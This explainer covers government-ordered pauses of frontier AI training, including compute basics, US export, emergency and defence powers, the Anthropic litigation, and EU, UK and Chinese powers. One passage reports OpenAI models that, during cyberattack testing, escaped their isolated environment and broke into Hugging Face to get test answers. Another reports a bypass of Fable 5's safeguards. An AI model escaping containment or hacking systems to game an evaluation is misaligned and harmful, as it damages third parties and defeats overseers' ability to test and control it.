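# Government-imposed pauses on frontier AI training: enforcement, nationalisation and public oversight

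## What a government-ordered training pause is, and why it is debated

In a government-ordered training pause, or mandated pause, a state orders companies to temporarily stop training the most powerful AI models and can punish those that do not comply. Campaigners have asked for one since at least 2023. The request was taken more seriously in 2026, when staff and executives at the leading AI companies began to say publicly that they might need to slow down and could not do it alone. Supporters want time for safety research and for public decisions about the technology. Opponents point to the benefits of AI and the danger of giving China the lead. Another objection is that if a government stopped private companies but kept its own laboratories running, the most powerful AI might end up in programmes that the public, courts and legislatures can barely see.

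### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Building one requires specialised chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. Analysts often count these chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A mix of chips with the processing power of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents. Companies install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and the fast connections that let the chips work as one machine.

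A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. In further training, people or automatic checks score the model's answers and its attempts at tasks such as repairing code, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A "training run" is any computation that produces a model or makes it more capable, so the term covers both stages.

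The size of a training run is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and is easy to estimate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, two to compute the guess and four to work out the correction. A model with N weights that trains on D tokens uses about 6 × N × D FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for these N counts only the weights used. With 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 20,000 of them would need about 65 days. A compute threshold is the total, say 10^25 FLOP, above which a rule applies.

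When training ends, the model's weights are a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Running it to get answers or actions is called inference. Inference also needs chips, often the same kind in the same buildings as training, and companies now use it to help build their next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's codebase. An order that stopped only training runs would therefore let much of AI development continue.

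### Pauses, blocks, shutdowns and bans

Several measures pass under the name of "stopping AI", and they stop different things.

A voluntary pause is one that a company chooses, alone or with others. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in August 2026, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The company set the terms of that pause and could end it at any time. Under a mandated pause, the government would set the terms and decide when the pause ended, and a company that resumed training early would face penalties.

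A block on release comes later than a training pause, once the model is finished. The developer may not sell or publish it but keeps the weights and, unless the order says otherwise, can use the model internally, even to help build a successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting the US government block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. His proposal, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would extend the same power to training and use inside a company.

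A shutdown stops inference, but the model's weights survive and the developer may be training something else in the meantime. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

A permanent ban has no date or condition for lifting it. Few people in the industry ask for one, though Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that the world may soon want either a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

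Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its AI work, does not necessarily stop training. When Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, the miners kept digging.

"Pacing", the word most company leaders now prefer, is looser than any of these. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses it to mean that companies should take long enough to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. He writes that it "does not mean halting model training".

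How much a measure slows AI progress depends on which work it lets continue. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled two of the milder options. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, with all other research continuing, would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, a figure he suspects is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers and their AI systems would keep working during the delay. A rule that no new model may help build its successors for the first 14 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if applied throughout the period of fast progress. Both estimates come from a speculative model and have wide uncertainty.

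### From an open letter to a live question

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 appeal from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and developers and independent experts were to use it to write shared safety protocols. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the appeal said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The labs did not stop, and no government required them to.

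Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, and his objection was always about how the extra months would be used. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn how to control later ones was, he writes, like doing human psychology on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety work. The letter also asked for time to develop rules and institutions, which does not require a capable model to study, so one can doubt his account of 2023 and still accept that the case for waiting is stronger when such a model exists.

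The biggest change was in the speed of AI progress. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can reliably finish alone had been doubling every seven months, and by mid-2026 it was doubling about every four. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes; two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours. Anthropic was also merging eight times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. Such figures raise concerns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors with little human involvement and progress outpaces anyone's ability to check it.

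Anthropic published these numbers on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American. It also said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides disputes. Anthropic thought this would be harder than past arms control, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and what they require has many ordinary uses. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that verification is possible, but added that such regimes took decades to build. A single lab could pause immediately, but that would mostly change which lab was ahead.

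Reactions to Anthropic's proposal were mixed. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, mocked the company for warning of catastrophe while racing ahead: "you want the government to save us from... you". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime industry critic, said Anthropic had no intention of pausing and was preparing the ground for its stock-market flotation. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself* reports both remarks, along with the view of Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, that the proposal was less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently. Marcus has a point in that an offer to stop once a verification system exists commits a company to very little while no such system exists, though the conditions may still be the right ones.

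Politicians still cite an incident from July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had some of their usual safeguards switched off and were in an isolated environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in software at the edge of that environment, used it to get out, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later.

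Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a similar, more capable swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. The incident is imperfect evidence in the debate about pauses because it happened during testing. An order against training would not have switched off the models involved, so it could have prevented the incident only if it had come before those models existed.

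On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need "the option to buy time", and that every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down first. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. An early version of the page lists 1,171 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, reports more than 1,300 signatories by 4 August and quotes his call for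 "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, but the share of staff who signed varied. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google, including DeepMind. Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent. Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely and supports the statement, thinks its mildness made so many signatures possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought it far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would stand, the authorities would close it.

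After Amodei published his September essay and several of his rivals publicly agreed with him, Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". He asked why company leaders would want rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) quotes a shorter version of his position: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month, the administration did produce the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that falls far short of an order to stop training. Amodei notes that the accord advocates steps similar to his own plan for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

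### Why some people want an order and not an agreement

The companies may say they would like to slow down, but they do not simply agree to, partly because each would have an incentive to cheat. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, yet each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. A penalty can change that. Suppose a company would gain G by training in secret, would face a penalty P if caught, and puts the chance of being caught at q. Obeying is the better bet only if q × P is larger than G. Under a voluntary agreement between companies, P is small, and G may be the lead in the most valuable technology in the world. A government order raises P, but it does not raise q unless the government can also find out who is training.

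Competition law is another obstacle. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to restrain competition, and a joint promise to improve their products more slowly looks much like such an agreement. Within weeks of Anthropic's June proposal, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the agreement largely took shape on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded favourably in public. They argue that slower progress makes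 a subscription worth less.

It is for the court to decide whether a few approving posts on one day amount to a legal agreement, and it is not obvious that they do. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. A company that stops training because the law compels it has made no agreement with its competitors, so a government order avoids the problem.

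Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, had already told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

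People also disagree about who should decide on a pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes harm more likely but points out that the man proposing the slowdown runs the company that is currently winning. An agreement among leading companies can protect their lead as well as the public. Some people in the industry also want companies not to make the decision themselves. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the July signatories, wrote that democratic processes, not individual labs, should set the pace of progress.

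The company leaders still do not support a mandated pause. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. Lifland answered the next day that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it safely can. Amodei does propose that a government be able to block an internal training run it judges too dangerous, which would already let it order a pause at one company. He and Lifland disagree more about whether and when to pause every company than about what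 powers a government should have.

### The argument that a ban would move the work into the state

Both men treat the government as the body that restrains others, but governments also want powerful AI for defence, intelligence and economic advantage. A state that stopped every private developer would remove its only domestic competitors. One argument against a mandated pause starts from this fact and has five premises.

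1. **A government could stop private training quickly.** It would need the legal power to give the order and some way of finding out, within days or weeks, whether companies had obeyed.
2. **The ban would not bind the state's own work.** An order addressed to private companies could leave out the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and perhaps the contractors who work for them.
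3. **The work would therefore move into the state.** The general name for this is displacement, the movement of banned work to a body the ban does not cover. Staff, chips and weights could pass to the government through nationalisation. They could also stay where they are under soft nationalisation, in which the state directs a company's AI work through contracts, orders and access rules without owning it.
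4. **State work would be less visible.** Some of it might become a classified programme, whose content, and sometimes existence, officials may disclose only to people with security clearance.
5. **Lower visibility would weaken oversight and concentrate power.** Courts, legislators, journalists and outside researchers would know less about what the models could do and who controlled them, and the few officials who did know would face fewer checks on how they used them.

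The premises need different kinds of evidence. The first two depend on statutes, their drafting and the means of inspection. The third is a prediction about behaviour, because an exemption allows a state to train frontier models but does not require it to, and the banned work might go to a foreign company instead. The fourth is a comparison with private developers. In their case, the public learned of the July break-in within weeks, from a company that was a victim of it. Nationalisation can also happen without a ban, in which case the argument starts at the third premise.

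## Powers governments already have to stop a developer

No US federal statute expressly lets an official order a company to stop training an AI model. A president who wanted to do so would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. The most likely candidates are laws on exports, foreign emergencies, defence production and military purchasing. The Trump administration used two of these powers against Anthropic in 2026 and threatened to use a third, so there is some evidence of how fast they work and what they cover.

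### The export-control order of June 2026

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The department usually makes such rules in public, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, with immediate effect. Officials have sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

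On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the rule covered its own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)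 reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round some of the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious the danger was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the bypass made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only a few minor flaws, and it later found in tests that several weaker models could find the same ones.

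Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. The departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony partly explains how the department acted three days after the release.

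The government backed down in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing and research.

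For those 18 days the order stopped only inference, and only on two models, while Anthropic's other models stayed online. It did not prevent the company's American staff from using Fable 5 internally or from training its successor, and the classifier that helped end the dispute was itself a product of training. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues more generally that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development.

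The conditions for a quick shutdown were about as favourable to the government as they could have been. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so they could withdraw it immediately, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic also chose to obey and negotiate rather than sue, and anyone with an account could see that the models had gone. A company can halt a training run just as quickly by saving the weights and stopping the job, but customers would not be able to tell whether it had done so.

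Export law is also a poor fit for training. A company that trains a model in Texas with American staff, and keeps the weights there, exports nothing. The department could still bar foreign nationals from working with the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest use of the statute because the weights are the technology itself. This would hurt companies that rely on foreign researchers, but the remaining staff could continue training. The department could also refuse a company permission to sell its models abroad until it stops training. Kessler hinted at this kind of leverage when he said companies now knew that his office had "tools at our disposal" if they skipped the government's voluntary pre-release review.

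Even the order against access had an uncertain legal basis. Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other applies when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that the department itself had said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export.

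Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using Fable 5 with receiving a program's machine-readable code. Under the export rules, a company can give that code to a foreign national in the United States without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question and reads the answer receives much less. The government would probably reply that rivals can train their own models on Fable 5's answers, which engineers call distillation. But distillation is also laborious, and it is hard to see why it should count if reverse engineering does not.

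Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the act's interagency and public-notice process, and what evidence would be enough to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued, claiming that the order went beyond both export law and emergency powers (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No judge appears to have decided whether using a model counts as exporting it.

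### Emergency economic powers

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Officials can then block or forbid dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A president can issue a sanctions order within hours and make it effective immediately.

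The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers only threats that come largely from abroad and property in which foreigners have an interest. When an American company trains a dangerous model in America, the threat does not obviously come from abroad. A government lawyer could answer that foreign spies may steal the weights and that foreign investors own parts of the leading AI companies. But that reading would extend the act to almost every large company in the country, and judges would probably resist it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. After that ruling, judges are unlikely to read "regulate" as allowing a ban on domestic computing.

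IEEPA also has an exception for "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the free exchange of works such as books and films. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a model and its outputs arguably fall within it. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so a ban on foreign access to a model has some precedent under IEEPA. Even so, in the essay's view, IEEPA is a weaker legal basis for the June order than export law.

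### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to secure military supplies from industry. If the president judges it necessary or appropriate for national defence, a company must fill government orders before private ones. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, although controlling the civilian market is subject to extra conditions. An order can take effect as soon as a company receives it.

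The US Defense Production Act mainly gives the government powers to make companies work. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, threatened to use it to compel Anthropic to supply its models without restrictions on their use. Using the act to stop work would take a more inventive reading. The government could, for example, order so much computing time from the cloud companies that they had none left for private training runs. This might well succeed, but the computing power would then shift from private to state use, as critics of a ban predict.

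The US government has used wartime allocation powers to close businesses. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to shut, so that their miners and machinery could go to metals the war effort needed. A government that wanted no one to train frontier models would have a different purpose, and would have to argue that leaving the chips idle, or giving them to less dangerous work, promotes national defence.

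The Defense Production Act may be more useful for finding out who is training. It lets officials demand information from companies, and in October 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could reinstate the reporting requirement without asking Congress, provided the act was still in force. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

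The Defense Production Act's penalties are also small. A company executive who wilfully disobeys a priority or allocation order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, compared with up to $1 million and 20 years for a wilful violation of export law.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Fourth, two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from military purchasing if its products pose a "supply chain risk". Section 3252 of Title 10 defines this as a risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system to spy on it or disrupt it. Before using that section, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Section 4713 of Title 41, enacted in 2018, has a shorter procedure for urgent cases. Neither section gives the Pentagon authority over what a supplier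 trains.

Hegseth used both against Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events. Anthropic had let the military use Claude, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On the afternoon of 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

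The announcement about contractors threatened Anthropic's training far more than the designation did. Amazon and the other cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing power also sell to the military. If Hegseth had forced them to choose between the two customers, Anthropic might have lost the chips it trains on. Without a boycott by suppliers, a designation reduces a company's sales and damages its reputation but leaves its data centres running. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, five weeks after the designation and released Fable 5 two months after that.

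Anthropic challenged Hegseth in two courts because he had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. It lost in one court but won in the District Court in California. On 26 March, that court provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It found that the government had breached the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also found no evidence that Anthropic could alter a model once the military had it, and held that section 3252 does not authorise a boycott by contractors.

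The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under section 4713. In April it called the questions "novel and difficult" but refused to suspend the designation while it considered them. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during an active conflict. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's final ruling, on 25 September, favoured the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the vote was two to one and that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

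The two courts took very different views of the danger, but their rulings can both stand because they apply different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems but may not order its contractors to shun Anthropic. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show it had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

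### How a company could fight a stop order

If the president cited one or more of these laws to order every frontier developer to stop training, the companies' best argument would be that Congress never granted that power. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because no statute authorized it, and the Court's tariff ruling suggests that it still expects Congress to clearly authorize presidential actions this large.

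The government would reply that words such as "allocate" and "regulate" are broad and that judges should defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did. Decisions under the 2018 export act are also harder to challenge, because Congress exempted them from most of the ordinary rules for contesting agency actions. But deference helps the government only when an order falls roughly within a statute's subject, and none of the four laws is about AI training.

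A company could also complain that it had no hearing before the government shut down its work. Anthropic won on this point in California, where the government could not show that the matter was too urgent to wait. The government would have a much better case for acting first and holding the hearing afterwards if a model had just broken out of its test environment. It could also argue that, since 1915, the Supreme Court has not required individual hearings for a general rule that covers many people. But so few companies train frontier models that a "general" rule might look like a decision about each of them.

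Free speech is a less obvious objection. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Developers could argue that a model is also a form of expression and that a ban on training suppresses it in advance. The government's best answer is that it objects to a dangerous computation, whatever the finished model might produce, and courts apply a milder test to rules of that kind. This answer would be convincing if the order covered every training run above a compute threshold, but much less so if it named one company whose chief executive had just criticised the president. In the California case, the government's own public statements damaged its position the most.

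Finally, a developer could sue for compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a company with billions of dollars in idle chips would seek compensation. Two Supreme Court rulings favour the government. In 1958 the court refused to compensate the owners of the gold mines because the government had neither taken possession of the mines nor used them. In 2002 it held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment either. A temporary order that left the chips idle would therefore be fairly safe from such claims. The owners would have a far stronger claim if officials used the chips for their own work. In either case, a claim for compensation would not normally stop the order from taking effect.

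Litigation also takes time. The California court granted Anthropic provisional relief about three weeks after the formal designation, and the June export order ended before a judge ruled on Legion's suit. An administration with a weak legal case could therefore probably stop a law-abiding company for a few weeks. A pause long enough for the safety research its supporters want would have to survive in court, which would probably require a new statute.

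### The EU, the UK and China

The European Union has the clearest written powers over frontier models, but they concern the models' availability on the market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this published legal basis with the ad hoc and partly secret American approach.

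These powers do not amount to a training pause, because the act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer ordered to withdraw a model from Europe could comply and still train the next one in America. The Commission would also normally evaluate a model and talk to its developer before ordering a recall, so the process would probably take longer than 90 minutes. The EU also has little control over its access to American models. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the American order in June ended that access within days.

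Britain has no AI statute of this kind, but it has an emergency law that could apply to AI training. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. The need must be urgent and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, and they take effect before Parliament votes on them. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make them again.

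On paper, the emergency powers in the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 are closer to a mandated pause than anything in American law. But they are meant for disasters, and ministers did not use them even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ministers would have to persuade Parliament, and perhaps a court, that a training run was a comparable threat. The maximum prison sentence for breaking regulations made under the Act is three months. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo a change of control over a sensitive company or asset, but a laboratory that carries on training does not trigger it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company could move a training run to data centres abroad.

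The Chinese government's power to stop a business extends beyond its written AI rules. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators suspend a service that breaks them, but they do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public. Officials have used other powers against businesses in other industries. In July 2021 the internet regulator opened a security review of Didi, a ride-hailing company that had just listed in New York, and two days later ordered app stores to remove its app. New customers could not download it for about 18 months. Later that July the central authorities banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects, which wiped out most of a huge industry within months.

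Didi's engineers could keep working during the review, so that case, like the June order in America, is evidence about the power to restrict access. The tutoring ban is better evidence that China could impose a pause, because the state prohibited an activity across a whole industry and the companies had little prospect of overturning the ban in court. If China's leaders decided to stop private frontier training, they could probably do it faster than any Western government and keep the order in force longer.

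## Bills that would let a regulator pause training

In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed several laws that would give officials explicit power over AI development. The most far-reaching, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would stop the largest training runs as soon as it took effect. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to switch off a model after a serious incident, but it would probably not apply to training. Neither bill has become law.

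### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most things. It would also temporarily pause work on "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would reach that total in about two weeks.

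The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It would not depend on an official showing that a particular model was dangerous, or on an accident happening first. Because Congress would have ordered the pause, developers would lose their best argument against a stop order issued under older laws, leaving them with weaker objections about free speech and property.

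When the pause ended, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model. Training a frontier model, which is now legal by default, would become illegal without permission, and the department could in effect continue the pause for one company by refusing it a charter. Casar defends this as normal regulation, saying that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

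The department would also look for "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Unlike a duty to watch for deception, a ban on any model capable of deceiving people might remove many existing products from the market.

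To enforce these rules, the department's secretary would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, including their data centres, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The secretary could also adjust the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed. This access raises the chance of catching a known company that cheats, but inspectors can only visit data centres they know about.

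Individual violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Wilkins adds that employees could face 10-year bans from the industry. These personal penalties may deter cheating more than a fine would, because a secret frontier run needs many skilled people to build and supervise it, and each would have a strong reason to refuse or to report it.

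### A narrower definition of superintelligence

The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence during September. The summary of 3 September included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. In the later text, as Stan reports it, the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Under both versions, a system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The earlier version gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example, and the later one adds the destruction of humanity.

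The first version was probably too broad for a permanent ban. Frontier models arguably already match people at many tasks, including programming, translation and answering exam questions, so it might have banned models that millions of people use. Casar says he does not want to pause all AI and is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The later version avoids most of this problem, but the department would still have to decide which humans to compare models with and how to count domains. A model might beat the average person in most domains years before it beat the best specialist in each.

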